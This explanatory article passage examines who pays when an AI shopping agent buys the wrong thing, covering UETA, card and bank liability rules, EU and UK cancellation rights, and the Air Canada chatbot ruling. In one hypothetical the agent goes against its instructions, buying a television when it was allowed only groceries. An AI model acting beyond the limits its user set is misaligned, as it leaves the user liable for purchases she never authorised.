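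The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can act without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The official comments treat the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. So Maya can't cancel an order just because software placed it and she never saw it.

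The law is less clear when the agent goes against its instructions. If Maya allowed the agent to buy only groceries and it bought a television, her lawyer could argue that she never authorised the purchase. The shop's lawyer would answer that the shop received a normal order from her account and had no way to know it was unauthorised. UETA lets a person undo some mistakes made when dealing with a seller's automated system, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the system gave no chance to correct them. But the mistake has to be the person's own, and a court might not count the agent's mistake as Maya's.

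Payment rules raise the same difficulty. An American credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but a use counts as authorised if the person who made it had, or appeared to have, the holder's permission. Maya gave the agent her card, so the bank could say that she gave permission. For bank accounts, federal rules generally hold customers responsible for payments made by a person they gave their login details to, until they tell the bank to stop that person's payments. Lawyers can dispute whether an AI agent, or the company that runs it, counts as such a person.

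Private protection covers some of the gap. Purchases that Muse makes through the payment service Link come with free cover for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns without a fee, plus a return guarantee for eligible purchases. That would help with a coat in the wrong size, but it is less useful for spoiled food and doesn't cancel a year's insurance contract.

European and British shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, whether or not an agent is involved. American federal law has no general equivalent. The European and British right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or a hotel room for a particular date, which are the kinds of things people ask personal agents to buy.

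| Mistake | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Coat in the wrong size | The shop's return policy, or Link's guarantee if eligible | 14 days to cancel |
| Too much fresh food | Usually the buyer pays | Usually the buyer pays |
| Non-refundable hotel on the wrong date | The buyer pays unless the hotel or the agent's maker agrees to refund it | The same |
| Purchase the user had forbidden | Unsettled | Unsettled, though 14 days to cancel may make the question unnecessary |

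In each of the last three rows, the user might try to recover the money from the agent's maker. The best-known case about a company's own chatbot partly supports her claim. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that chatbot spoke for the seller, and Meta can argue that Muse speaks for the user.

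New EU rules on defective products treat software as a product, and apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damage to property and loss of data. If a defect led an agent to buy granola with peanuts and Maya's child fell ill, a family in the EU could have a claim against the agent's maker. The rules don't cover money wasted on an unwanted purchase, so the dog owner with the expensive insurance would have to rely on the insurer's cancellation terms or Meta's goodwill.
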